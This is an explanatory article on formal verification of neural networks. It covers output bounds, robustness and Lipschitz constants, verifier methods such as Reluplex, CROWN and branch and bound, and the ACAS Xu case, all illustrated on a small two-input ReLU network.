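# Formal verification of neural networks on simplified models: output bounds, robustness and consistency of values

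## What does it mean to prove something about a neural network?

Formal verification of a neural network means proving mathematically that the network has a stated property for every input in a stated set. Much of the work has aimed at systems where a wrong output could kill people, such as aircraft controllers, self-driving cars and medical software. The properties are usually modest, such as that an output never leaves a certain range, or that a decision stays the same when the input shifts slightly. Formal verification is attractive for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, because a proof also covers the inputs nobody thought to try.

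### A network as a fixed function

A neural network takes a list of numbers and returns a list of numbers. In between, the numbers pass through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the values from the layer before it by fixed weights, adds the results together with a constant, and applies a simple non-linear function to the total. In verification work that function is most often the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns the larger of z and 0:

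ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

If the total is positive, it passes through unchanged and the unit is "active"; if it is negative, it becomes 0 and the unit is "inactive". *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) writes a whole layer as V_i = ReLU(W_i V_{i−1} + B_i), where V_i holds the values in layer i, W_i the weights and B_i the constants. Training sets the weights. Once it stops, they no longer change, and the network is an ordinary mathematical function f, as precisely defined as a polynomial but far longer to write out.

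A very small network will serve as the running example. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and one output:

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2)

What values can y take? Each ReLU is either active or inactive, which leaves four cases.

| x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 | y equals | Range of y in this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or more | 0 or more | 2·x1 | 0 to 2 |
| 0 or more | below 0 | x1 + x2 | 0 to 2 |
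| below 0 | 0 or more | x1 − x2 | 0 to 2 |
| below 0 | below 0 | 0 | 0 |

Within each case the network is a linear expression, so its minimum and maximum are easy to find, and y never goes below 0 or above 2 in any of them. With x2 held at 0, y takes every value from 0 to 2 as x1 moves from 0 to 1, so the range of y is exactly 0 to 2. This four-line proof covers infinitely many inputs, but the number of cases can double with every ReLU, so a network with 300 ReLUs can have up to 2^300 cases.

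Most AI models that write text are transformers. A transformer is a network that processes a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words, each turned into a list of numbers) and computes a score for every possible next token. It contains "attention" layers, in which the values at one position in the text depend on the values at others. A transformer with fixed weights is a function from numbers to numbers, even if it is as large as a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time), so the verification question has a definite meaning for it too.

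### The verification problem

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, state the problem in its usual form. Let X be a set of inputs and P a condition on outputs. The task is to decide whether

for all x in X, P(f(x)).

X and P together make up the property, also known as the specification. A verifier, a program that tries to determine whether the property holds, usually searches for a counterexample, which is an x in X for which P(f(x)) is false. If none exists, the property holds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's annual contest, in which every specification is written as a description of a counterexample, so "unsatisfiable" means that the property holds.

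For the small network, "y is at most 2" is true. "y is at most 1.99" is false, and the input (1, 0), where y equals 2, is a counterexample. A test that finds a counterexample disproves the claim, but a passing test confirms it only for the input tested. The inputs that violate the second claim fill about a quarter of one percent of the square of possible inputs, so a hundred random tests would miss all of them about 78% of the time, and a thousand would still miss them about 8% of the time. With only two inputs, a tester could check a fine grid of points across the square instead. With five inputs and a hundred values for each, the grid already has ten billion points, and checking them all would still not rule out a failure between two of them.

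Proof has a cost of its own, which is that P has to be mathematics. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, takes the case of an image classifier for animals. One would like to prove that it recognises a dog as a dog, but anyone who could write down exactly which pictures show a dog would probably not need the network. What people can write down is more limited, and most of it falls into three families:

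- **Output bounds:** for every input in X, the outputs stay within stated limits.
- **Robustness:** when the input changes little, the output changes little, or the decision does not change at all.
- **Consistency:** the outputs for two or more inputs do not contradict one another, as they would if a network ranked A above B, B above C and C above A.

Specifying good values is even harder than specifying what counts as a dog, and nobody has a formula for either. Consistency properties avoid this problem by not specifying which answer is right. In Bollig's fairness example, the network must give the same decision to any two loan applicants who differ only in a sensitive feature such as gender. This specification compares two outputs without defining who deserves a loan, so a network that refuses everyone satisfies it.

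### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns "proved" or "broken" rather than "unknown". Neither quality implies the other. A verifier that always returns "unknown" is sound but useless. One that always returns "proved" is complete in this sense, but it is much worse because it reports false properties as proved.

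Serious verifiers are sound by design and differ in completeness. The quick ones replace the exact set of outputs with an over-approximation, a larger set that includes every output the network can produce and possibly others. On the small network one might reason that x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are each at most 2, so that y is at most 4. This is correct, and it is enough to prove that y never exceeds 5. It is not enough to prove that y never exceeds 3, although that is true as well, and a verifier with no better argument has to return "unknown". Complete verifiers go on from there by splitting the problem into cases, as the table above does. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reproduce a description of one tool, PyRAT, that claims both qualities for ReLU networks: its bounds always enclose the true outputs,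 and with enough time it always reaches a true-or-false result. (Soundness also has a sense for simplified models, where it means that a proof about the simplified model implies the property for the original network.)

"Enough time" can be very long, because the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks and no known method is fast on all cases.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a result of "proved" usually rests on the verifier being right, and verifiers are software with bugs. The competition's rules reflect this by awarding 10 points for a correct result and deducting 150 for an incorrect one. If two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to produce a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues also describe SoundnessBench, a benchmark whose designers planted counterexamples that standard search methods have trouble finding, to catch tools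 that wrongly report "proved". One entrant, SobolBox, samples many inputs, searches for extreme outputs and reports that a property holds if the outputs it finds stay within the limits. Its developer describes those results as high-confidence but unsound. The method is testing rather than proof, because sampling can only underestimate how far the outputs spread.

### Near one input, or everywhere

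Properties also differ in how large X is. A local property concerns the inputs close to one chosen input, while a global property concerns every input the network could receive. Two common measures of distance are the largest change in any single coordinate and Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. From (0, 0) to (0.3, 0.4), the largest change is 0.4 and the Euclidean distance is 0.5. The two measures give similar values in two dimensions but can differ greatly when inputs have many coordinates. For a small colour image of 3,072 numbers, changing every number by 1/255, a barely visible amount, gives a distance of about 0.004 by the largest change and about 0.22 by the Euclidean measure.

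Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally-robust at an input x if it assigns the same label to x and to every input within distance δ of x, where distance is the largest change in any coordinate. Suppose the small network raises an alarm whenever y is at least 0.5. At the input (0.5, 0), y is 1 and the alarm sounds. Both ReLUs are active for every input within 0.1 of that point, so y equals 2·x1 and lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The alarm sounds for all of these inputs, so the network is locally robust at (0.5, 0) for δ = 0.1. It is not locally robust there for δ = 0.3, because y is 0.4 at (0.2, 0) and the alarm does not sound.

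The square of inputs within 0.1 of (0.5, 0) is then a verified region, meaning a set of inputs for which the property is proven to hold. The proof does not establish whether the property holds outside this region.

No network that raises the alarm for some inputs and not for others can have the same guarantee at every input in a connected set like this square, because there has to be a boundary somewhere, and inputs just on either side of it get different decisions. Katz and colleagues therefore define global robustness in terms of the output values: if two inputs differ by at most δ, each output may differ by at most ε. To check this, they place two copies of the network side by side and let the inputs vary together. This doubles the number of ReLUs and removes the restriction to a small neighbourhood, and they managed it only for small networks.

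### Collision avoidance and the first large proofs

The case that established the field was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses the distance, angles and speeds of two aircraft to produce one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its developers had stored the advisories in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, a concern for certified aircraft hardware. An array of 45 small neural networks, with 300 ReLUs each, could replace the table and take up less than 3 megabytes. Earlier certification work had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues judged this insufficient to show that a continuous function has no faulty behaviour anywhere.

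Reluplex is a solver that extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for systems of linear inequalities. It starts by assigning values to all the units and lets some ReLUs temporarily break the rule that output equals max(0, input). It then repairs the violations one at a time. It splits the problem into an active and an inactive case only when a particular ReLU keeps breaking the rule, and it rarely had to do this for more than a small fraction of the 300 ReLUs. Earlier dedicated tools had handled networks of 10 to 20 hidden units.

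Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, most of them on one network and some on nearly all 45. For 42 networks, they proved that the system never outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and closing. The proof covers only a narrow region, with distances between 1,500 and 1,800 feet and both aircraft flying at close to 1,000 feet per second or more. They proved another property, a limit on one score when the intruder is far away and slow, for 41 networks, but the check timed out on the other 4 and took more than four and a half days in total. They also found that one network did not match the original table, which confirmed a discrepancy already seen in simulation and marked the network for retraining.

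Another property required that a distant, slow intruder never make "clear of conflict" the worst-scored option. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested. The researchers later decided that this behaviour was acceptable, because the networks had a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory. The solver had correctly found violations of a specification that was itself wrong. None of the ten properties covered whether aircraft following the advisories would avoid a collision. That would need a proof about the aircraft as well as the networks, which Katz and colleagues left for later work.

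As Reluplex ran, it derived tighter lower and upper limits on each unit. A unit whose input cannot be negative is always active and needs no split, and often, after Reluplex had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, these limits fixed all the rest. Later researchers made computing such limits their main method. Bound propagation computes guaranteed lower and upper limits for each layer from those of the layers before it. This is mostly matrix multiplication, so graphics processors can do it for thousands of cases at once. The leading tool of this kind, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch and bound, which splits an undecided problem into cases and bounds each case until all are settled. α,β-CROWN took first place in the competition every year from 2021 to 2024, according to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, and again in 2025 and 2026. NeuralSAT, which still uses a solver's case-by-case search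 but builds bounds into it, came second in 2025 and fourth in 2026.

The ACAS Xu networks are still among the benchmarks. The 2026 set has 186 combinations of network and property. In the original experiments these took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Ladner and colleagues allowed each tool 116 seconds.

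## How is a bound on a network's outputs proved?

Some bounds need no proof, because the last step of the network guarantees them. A classifier usually ends in a softmax, which turns its scores s_1, …, s_n into probabilities:

p_i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_n))

Every p_i lies between 0 and 1 whatever the network's weights are, even if they are random. Engineers can make other bounds trivial to prove too. If a steering command must never exceed 30 degrees, one line of code that caps larger values at 30 guarantees this without any analysis of the network.

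A bound is useful when it depends on what the network learned, and such a bound normally applies to a stated set of inputs. For example, one might want to prove that a controller brakes with at least a certain force whenever an obstacle is closer than 20 metres, or that a medical risk score stays below 0.1 for every patient whose measurements are all in the normal range. Katz and colleagues proved a bound of this kind on one ACAS Xu score for distant, slow intruders. Softmax outputs can also have useful bounds. With two classes, p_1 is at most 0.1 exactly when s_1 − s_2 is at most −ln 9, or about −2.2, so a limit on a probability becomes a limit on the difference between two scores.

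Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, write these properties in the form c·z + d ≤ 0, where z is the list of outputs, c is a list of fixed numbers and d is a constant. A verifier proves the property by computing an upper limit on the left-hand side that holds for every input in the set and checking that this limit is at most 0. Methods differ in how close the limit comes to the true maximum and in how much computation they need.

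The small network computes y = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2), where z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2. For inputs between −1 and 1, the claim "y is at most 2.5" is true, since the maximum of y is 2.

### Intervals

Interval propagation is the simplest form of bound propagation and stores only a lower and an upper limit for every unit. For the weighted sums it is convenient to describe an interval by its centre μ and half-width r. If a layer has weights W and constants b, then

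μ_new = W μ + b and r_new = |W| r

where |W| is W with every minus sign removed. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both ends of an interval gives the new interval. Gowal and colleagues put the whole cost at about two ordinary runs of the network.

In the small network, z1 and z2 each have centre 0 and half-width 2, so y lies between 0 and 4. The upper limit of 4 is as loose as before. Since it is more than 2.5, the answer is "unknown".

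The limit is too high because the intervals for z1 and z2 don't show how the two are related. z1 reaches 2 only at the input (1, 1), where z2 is 0. This kind of error grows with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced tighter limits with intervals inside parts of some digit-recognition networks. The final limits moved by about 4 to 6 in a network with four layers of 256 units, and by 750 or more in one with six layers.

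Some of the loss of precision is easy to avoid. Suppose two scores are s_1 = h + 1 and s_2 = h, where h lies between 0 and 10. Bounding each score separately gives a difference between −9 and 11, although the difference is always 1. Gowal and colleagues therefore merge the last layer of weights with the property before computing any bounds, which cancels h. They also found that when interval bounds are part of the training objective, the network adapts until those bounds become tight. Interval bounds are much looser on networks trained without verification in mind.

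### Straight lines instead of intervals

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which tracks how each unit depends on the inputs. It does this by replacing each ReLU with a straight line that is never below it and another that is never above it.

Let l and u be the lower and upper limits on a ReLU's input z. If z cannot change sign, the ReLU is already linear and needs no approximation. The ReLU is undecided when l is negative and u is positive, and then the best upper line runs from the point (l, 0) to the point (u, u):

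ReLU(z) ≤ u / (u − l) · (z − l)

For the lower line, ReLU(z) ≥ α·z holds for any slope α between 0 and 1.

CROWN then works backwards from the output. To get an upper limit, it replaces each ReLU by its upper line if the ReLU's weight is positive, and by its lower line if the weight is negative. It then writes each z in terms of the layer before, and repeats these steps until only the network's inputs remain. The result is a linear expression in the inputs. Its maximum over a box is its value at the centre plus, for each input, the absolute value of that input's coefficient times the box's half-width in that input.

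In the small network l is −2 and u is 2 for both ReLUs, so the upper line is z/2 + 1. Substituting gives

y ≤ (z1/2 + 1) + (z2/2 + 1) = x1 + 2 ≤ 3

The x2 terms cancel, which was not possible with intervals, and the limit drops from 4 to 3. That is still above 2.5, so the answer is again "unknown". The remaining error comes from the lines. At (1, 1), z2 and its ReLU are both 0, but the upper line is 1.

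Drawing the lines for a deeper network requires l and u for every hidden ReLU, and CROWN finds them by running the same substitution from each layer in turn. Zhang and colleagues obtained a certified limit for a network with more than 10,000 units in about a minute on one processor core. Their lines can also bound smooth functions such as the sigmoid. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, required the upper and lower lines to be parallel. Without this requirement, CROWN could certify decisions within a distance up to 26% larger.

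Any value of the slope α between 0 and 1 is valid, so a verifier can search for the values that give the tightest limit, using the same gradient methods that train networks. This method is called α-CROWN. If the search stops early, the limit is less tight but still sound. *Fast and Complete* (2020) used such a search within branch and bound and reported speed-ups of up to five times over the verifiers of that time.

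In the small network, if the lower lines for both ReLUs have the same slope α, y is at least α·z1 + α·z2 = 2α·x1, which can be as low as −2α. A slope of 1 therefore gives a lower limit of −2, while a slope of 0 gives 0, the true minimum. The upper limit of 3 does not depend on the lower lines, so changing their slopes cannot improve it.

### Splitting into cases

When the linear bounds are too loose to prove a property, the verifier can use branch and bound. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure. The verifier keeps a list of open problems, starting with the original one. It takes a problem from the list and computes a bound on the network's output. If the bound proves the property, the problem is closed. Otherwise, the verifier picks an undecided ReLU with input z and adds two new problems to the list,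 one with z ≥ 0 and one with z < 0. The property is proved once the list is empty.

For the small network, the verifier splits the ReLU on z1 first.

| Case | Bound | Upper limit on y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1 < 0 | y ≤ z2/2 + 1 | 2 | proved |
| z1 ≥ 0 | y ≤ z1 + z2/2 + 1 | 3 | split again |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 < 0 | y = z1 | 2 | proved |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0 | y = z1 + z2 = 2·x1 | 2 | proved |

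The three closed cases cover the whole square, so y is never above 2, which is a tighter bound than the claim required and is the exact maximum. The case z1 < 0 closed without a second split. In a large network, only closing cases early keeps the search from going through every combination of active and inactive ReLUs. If the verifier fixes every ReLU in a case, the network is linear there, and a standard linear solver can determine exactly whether the case contains a counterexample.

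Each split also adds a condition on the inputs, which the backward substitution of CROWN does not use. Suppose the verifier wants a lower limit on y in the case z1 ≥ 0. Replacing the ReLU on z2 by its lower line with slope 0 leaves y ≥ z1, and over the whole square z1 can be −2. But z1 is not negative in this case, so subtracting β·z1, for any β of 0 or more, can only make the right-hand side smaller:

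y ≥ z1 − β·z1 = (1 − β)·z1

The lower limit is −2 with β = 0, −1 with β = 0.5, and 0 with β = 1, which is exact. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) attaches such a multiplier to every split and proves that any set of non-negative multipliers gives a valid limit. The verifier can therefore tune α and β together by gradient search instead of calling a linear solver for each case.

The order of the splits makes no difference in the small network, but it matters a great deal in large ones. A split makes one ReLU linear, which removes the error from its two lines. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) says that scalability depends critically on which ReLU is split, because a split that removes little error still doubles the number of cases.

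Other recent work reduces the computation each case needs or skips some cases. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) shrinks the input region using linear conditions that the verifier has already derived. In the last row of the table, for example, the conditions z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0 add up to 2·x1 ≥ 0, so the verifier can drop half of the square. Ren and colleagues observed that limits nearly always improve as splits accumulate. In the search trees of the verifier α,β-CROWN, the limits never got worse along 72% to 99% of the paths, depending on the network. Their tool, BMiner, estimates from the rate of improvement how many splits a case will need, makes them all at once, and backtracks if it made too many. On 500 problems from five image classifiers, its better version took 17% to 29% less time on average than α,β-CROWN. The largest reduction was 44.7%, and in the worst case BMiner was 16.7% slower.

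### What "unknown" means

For the small network, interval propagation returns "unknown" for every claimed maximum from 2 up to just below 4, even though all of those claims are true. A better method or more time can change the result for the same network and claim from "unknown" to "proved", so "unknown" is not in itself evidence of danger.

Published error rates often count an input as a failure when the verifier could not settle it. Gowal and colleagues gave an exact solver ten minutes per image, then tried a faster approximate method, and counted every image that was still unsettled as one that an attacker could exploit. They point out that their reported rates may therefore be too high. This convention is sensible for a safety guarantee, but it gives an upper limit on the number of failures rather than an exact count.

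"Unknown" is not evidence of safety either. Ren and colleagues report that, on one of their networks, α,β-CROWN proved 83 of 100 properties, found no counterexamples and left 17 undecided after 1,000 seconds each. Oliva, a tool designed to find counterexamples quickly, found them for 10 of the 100. Since α,β-CROWN is sound, all 10 must be among the 17. BMiner proved 85 properties, so at least 2 of the 17 were true.

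After an "unknown" result, the natural next step is to search for a counterexample, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists. Gowal and colleagues show a picture of a handwritten eight for which a standard attack, with 200 steps and 10 random restarts, found no change that fooled the network. An exhaustive search found a change within the same size limit that made the network read the eight as a two.

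### Solvers and sets

Linear relaxation is the most common approach today, but older families of methods are still in use, and they have a lot in common with it. Mixed-integer programming passes the whole problem to a general optimiser. For each undecided ReLU with output a, it introduces a variable δ that must be 0 or 1, together with four inequalities:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u·δ, a ≤ z − l·(1 − δ)

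These constraints force a to equal z when δ = 1 and 0 when δ = 0, so they describe the ReLU exactly. If δ may take any value between 0 and 1, the highest possible a is u/(u − l)·(z − l), which is CROWN's upper line. The optimiser starts from this relaxed version, then branches on the values of δ, so it also does branch and bound, with a slower but more precise calculation in each case.

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, handles the ReLU rule directly. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, version 2.0 adds up the amounts by which the ReLUs break the rule and tries to reduce the total to zero. If it succeeds, it has found a counterexample. NeuralSAT uses a technique from logic solvers. When it finds that a combination of active and inactive ReLUs is impossible, it records the combination and skips every later case that contains it.

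Set-based methods push a geometric shape through the network. For intervals, the shape is a box. Another option is a zonotope, which is a centre plus a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by a coefficient that varies between −1 and 1. Units that depend on the same input share a coefficient, so terms can cancel as they do in CROWN. Every undecided ReLU adds a new coefficient to account for its error. For the small network, a standard zonotope method puts y between −1 and 3. The upper limit is tighter than with intervals, but the lower limit is looser.

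Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) compared zonotopes and boxes on real networks in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*. On a classifier of small colour images with ordinary training, zonotopes proved 54% of the queries in one set and boxes only 13%. On one trained to be provably robust, boxes proved 98.9% and zonotopes 97.6%. DeepPoly, a close relative of CROWN, was about eight times slower than zonotopes in one of their tests, so they left it out of the main experiments.

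Star sets extend zonotopes by adding linear inequalities on the coefficients. A star set can represent exactly the part of a shape where z1 ≥ 0, so splitting a ReLU adds no approximation error, but the number of sets can double with every split. The tool nnenum starts with zonotopes and switches to star sets for the problems that need them.

### Bounding several ReLUs together

CROWN's limit of 3 for the small network is the best that any method can do if it draws lines for each ReLU separately. The error disappears if one inequality covers both. Each upper line states that ReLU(z) − z/2 is at most 1, so adding the two gives

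(ReLU(z1) − z1/2) + (ReLU(z2) − z2/2) ≤ 2

However, the left-hand side is at most 1. It equals half of |z1| + |z2|, which is the larger of |x1| and |x2|, and neither of these exceeds 1. If we replace the 2 on the right-hand side with 1, the bound on y becomes x1 + 1, which is at most 2. This proves the claim without branching.

This is a multi-neuron relaxation. A network has an enormous number of groups of ReLUs, and each inequality takes time to compute, so Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, compute joint inequalities only for two or three ReLUs from a single layer. They choose these ReLUs with a scoring rule adapted from branch and bound. To tighten an inequality, they calculate its right-hand side separately for every combination of active and inactive ReLUs in the group and keep the loosest value. In the small network, all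 four combinations give 1. Counted over every group of two or more of the chosen ReLUs, there are 4 combinations to bound for two ReLUs and 20 for three, and there would be 72 for four.

They built this into Marabou and tried it on 344 robustness queries about networks that classify handwritten digits, with a time limit of just under four hours per query. The three versions below differ only in the first round of bounding, and all use DeepPoly for the rest of the bounding.

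| First round of bounding | Queries solved, of 344 | Average time per solved query |
|---|---|---|
| Each ReLU separately (DeepPoly) | 202 | 751 seconds |
| Joint bounds for a few chosen ReLUs | 301 | 619 seconds |
| Joint bounds for nearly all ReLUs | 94 | 4,622 seconds |

Computing joint bounds almost everywhere made Marabou far worse, because it took up most of the running time. The gain from the selective version was uneven. On one network with eight layers of 100 units, it solved 98 of 100 queries, while DeepPoly solved 33. On another, both solved 18 of 36. On a third, which multiplies units together and ends in a softmax, joint bounds nearly everywhere did best and solved all 36. The average times are not strictly comparable, since each covers only the queries that version solved. These networks are all small, so the experiments give little evidence of how the method would scale.

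A related approach adds cutting planes during the search. These are inequalities over several variables that remove impossible combinations of values. GCP-CROWN adds general cutting planes to bound propagation, and BICCOS derives them from combinations of ReLU states that the search has already ruled out.

### Reusing proofs

Verifiers often run long series of nearly identical queries, for example about the same image with different groups of pixels altered, and starting each one from scratch repeats much of the work. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a method that stores the combinations of ReLU states that one query ruled out. In later queries, it checks each case against these combinations before computing bounds. This is safe when the new input set lies inside the old one and the output condition is the same, because a combination with no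 counterexample in the larger set has none in the smaller one.

Das and colleagues study a different method, based on templates. A template is a box of values at some middle layer for which the verifier has proved that the rest of the network behaves correctly. For a new query, the verifier computes limits only up to that layer. If they fit inside the template, the property is proved and the remaining layers can be skipped. If a network has L layers of equal cost, the template sits after layer k, and a share ρ of the queries fit inside it, then

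speed-up = 1 / (1 + overhead − ρ·(L − k)/L)

where the overhead is the cost of building the templates and comparing queries with them, as a share of the original work. With seven layers, a template after the third and 80% of the queries fitting, the saving is about 46% and the speed-up at most 1.84. If no queries fit, only the overhead is left.

The tests used 12 image classifiers with 750,000 queries each. Combining each classifier with either boxes or zonotopes, and with one of two ways of generating the queries, gave 48 configurations. An established policy, with one template at each of two fixed layers, gave speed-ups of up to 1.91 times in some cases and made verification 1% to 14% slower in the others.

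Das and colleagues' explanation is that a template has to allow for every ReLU that is undecided in any query it covers. If different queries leave different ReLUs undecided, a template wide enough for all of them has so many undecided ReLUs that the verifier can no longer prove anything about it. They measured the share of ReLUs that stay decided across queries, and in most cases templates worked more often where this share was higher. The share doesn't fully explain the results, since in some colour-image networks the early layers had a high share but templates still rarely fitted.

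Their own tool, FastCert, runs 200 sample queries per image, then chooses the layers and the number of templates, or uses none. On average it was 1.13 times as fast as the fixed policy, and it did better in 46 of the 48 configurations. In one digit network, only 0.5% of the queries fitted the templates at the fixed layers, compared with 88.7% at the layers FastCert chose, which turned a 9% loss of speed into a 17% gain. Its best speed-up over no reuse was 2.1 times. The templates work only for queries about the image they came from, so the verifier has to build new ones for each image.

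## How is it proved that small input changes cause only small output changes?

The usual way to prove robustness is through a single number that limits how fast the output can change as the input changes. The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest L for which

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · |x − x′|

holds for every two inputs x and x′ in a given set, where the bars stand for the chosen measure of distance. If the set contains all possible inputs, L is the global constant. If it contains only the inputs near one chosen point, L is a local constant, which is never larger than the global one and often much smaller.

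In the small network, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), distance is the largest change in either input. There are four cases, depending on which ReLUs are active, and y equals 2·x1, x1 + x2, x1 − x2 or 0. If neither input changes by more than δ, the first three expressions can change by at most 2δ, and the last does not change. The straight line between two inputs may pass through several cases, but y has no jumps, so it changes by at most 2 per unit of distance along the whole line. The global constant is therefore 2. Within 0.25 of (−0.5, 0), both ReLUs are inactive and y stays at 0, so the local constant there is 0.

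### From the constant to a safe radius

Suppose the network raises an alarm when y is at least 2. At (0.5, 0) y is 1, so the alarm is silent, and the margin (the gap between y and the threshold) is 1. Moving the input by r changes y by at most L·r, so the alarm stays silent as long as L·r is less than 1. In general,

safe radius = margin / L

and the decision is the same for every input closer than this radius. With L = 2 the radius is 0.5. No method could prove more, because the alarm does sound at (1, 0), which is exactly 0.5 away. A verifier that knows only that L is at most 4 proves a radius of 0.25.

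Overestimating L still gives a valid proof, though for a smaller region. The proof can't rely on the steepest slope found in a sample of inputs, because that slope may be lower than L and lead to a false result.

A classifier with many classes has a margin against each rival class. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, compute a radius for each rival and keep the smallest. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, use one Euclidean Lipschitz constant, L, for the whole list of scores and divide the smallest margin by √2·L. The √2 appears because the smallest change that closes a gap g between two scores lowers one and raises the other by g/2 each, which is a Euclidean change of g/√2.

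A small constant does not by itself guarantee a large radius, because the radius also depends on the margin. Dividing all the scores by 100 divides both L and every margin by 100, so the radius stays the same. A local constant holds only in the region it describes. The local constant of 0 around (−0.5, 0) therefore proves nothing beyond a distance of 0.25, although a constant of 0 that held everywhere would allow an unlimited radius.

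### Multiplying the layers

The easiest upper limit on L to compute is the product of the layers' separate limits. If one layer stretches distances by at most a factor a and the next by at most b, the two together stretch them by at most a·b. ReLU never increases a distance, so only the weights matter. If distance is measured as the largest change in any coordinate, a layer's factor is the largest sum of absolute weights in any of its rows. The small network has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) in its first layer and (1, 1) in its last, so each layer's factor is 2 and the limit is 2 · 2 = 4, twice the true constant. As with interval propagation, the limit is too high because the calculation treats z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2 as if both could rise by the full amount at once.

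For Euclidean distance, the factor is the spectral norm of the weight matrix, which is the most the matrix can multiply any vector's length. Power iteration finds this norm quickly by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix and its transpose, as *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) notes.

The bound is loose, and it gets looser with depth. In *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, Scaman and Virmaux (2018) trained networks with two inputs and 20 units per layer, small enough for a grid search to come close to the true Lipschitz constant. Their refinement, SeqLip, treats neighbouring layers together.

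| Layers | Product of layer norms | SeqLip | Grid search (close to the true constant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 | 21 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 73 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

With ten layers the product is more than 1,000 times too large. It is calculated as if each layer's output pointed in the direction that the next layer stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux calculated that if one direction dominates in every layer and these directions are random, the product is too large by a factor of about π for every activation layer. For AlexNet, an early image classifier, the product was about 36 million and SeqLip gave about 5.5 million. They could not say how far either figure is from the true constant. The SeqLip figure is also not a proven upper bound, because SeqLip uses a greedy search in wide layers, and Fazlyab and colleagues point out that the result may be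 below the true constant.

### Exact constants

Scaman and Virmaux also proved that computing the global constant exactly is NP-hard, even for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. In such a network with one output, each hidden unit adds a fixed vector to the slope when active and nothing when inactive. In the small network these vectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1). In Euclidean distance, the constant is the length of the longest sum that any choice of active units can produce, and n units allow up to 2^n choices. Finding the longest sum is a known NP-hard problem, and Scaman and Virmaux showed how to turn any instance of it into a network.

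It may be possible to compute the exact Lipschitz constant for a small region. Bound propagation can show that most ReLUs never change state there, and if k ReLUs remain undecided, there are at most 2^k slopes to compare. Within 0.25 of (0.5, 0), no ReLUs are undecided, so the only slope is (2, 0) and the local constant is exactly 2. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) states that local constants can be computed to any desired accuracy in polynomial time when the radius is small enough. It adds that bound propagation stops being informative when the region is large, so these methods do not replace a global constant.

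### Semidefinite programming

LipSDP, the method of Fazlyab and colleagues, lies between the product bound and the exact Lipschitz constant in both computation and tightness. It uses the fact that the slope of a ReLU between any two points is between 0 and 1. If the input of a ReLU changes by u and its output by v, then v lies between 0 and u, so v·(u − v) ≥ 0.

The small network with x1 held at 0 shows how this helps. It then computes y = ReLU(x2) + ReLU(−x2), which is the absolute value of x2 and has a constant of 1. The product of the Euclidean layer norms is √2 · √2 = 2. Let x2 change by d, and let p and q be the resulting changes in the outputs of the two ReLUs, so that y changes by p + q. The slope condition gives p·(d − p) ≥ 0 and q·(−d − q) ≥ 0. Adding twice each of these to (p + q)² and rearranging gives

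(p + q)² + 2p·(d − p) + 2q·(−d − q) = d² − (d − p + q)² ≤ d²

The added terms are never negative, so (p + q)² is at most d², and the constant is at most 1. In a larger network, the solver has to find the multipliers (both 2 in this example) that allow the smallest factor in front of d². This is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem in which a quadratic expression must never change sign. Standard solvers can find its global optimum.

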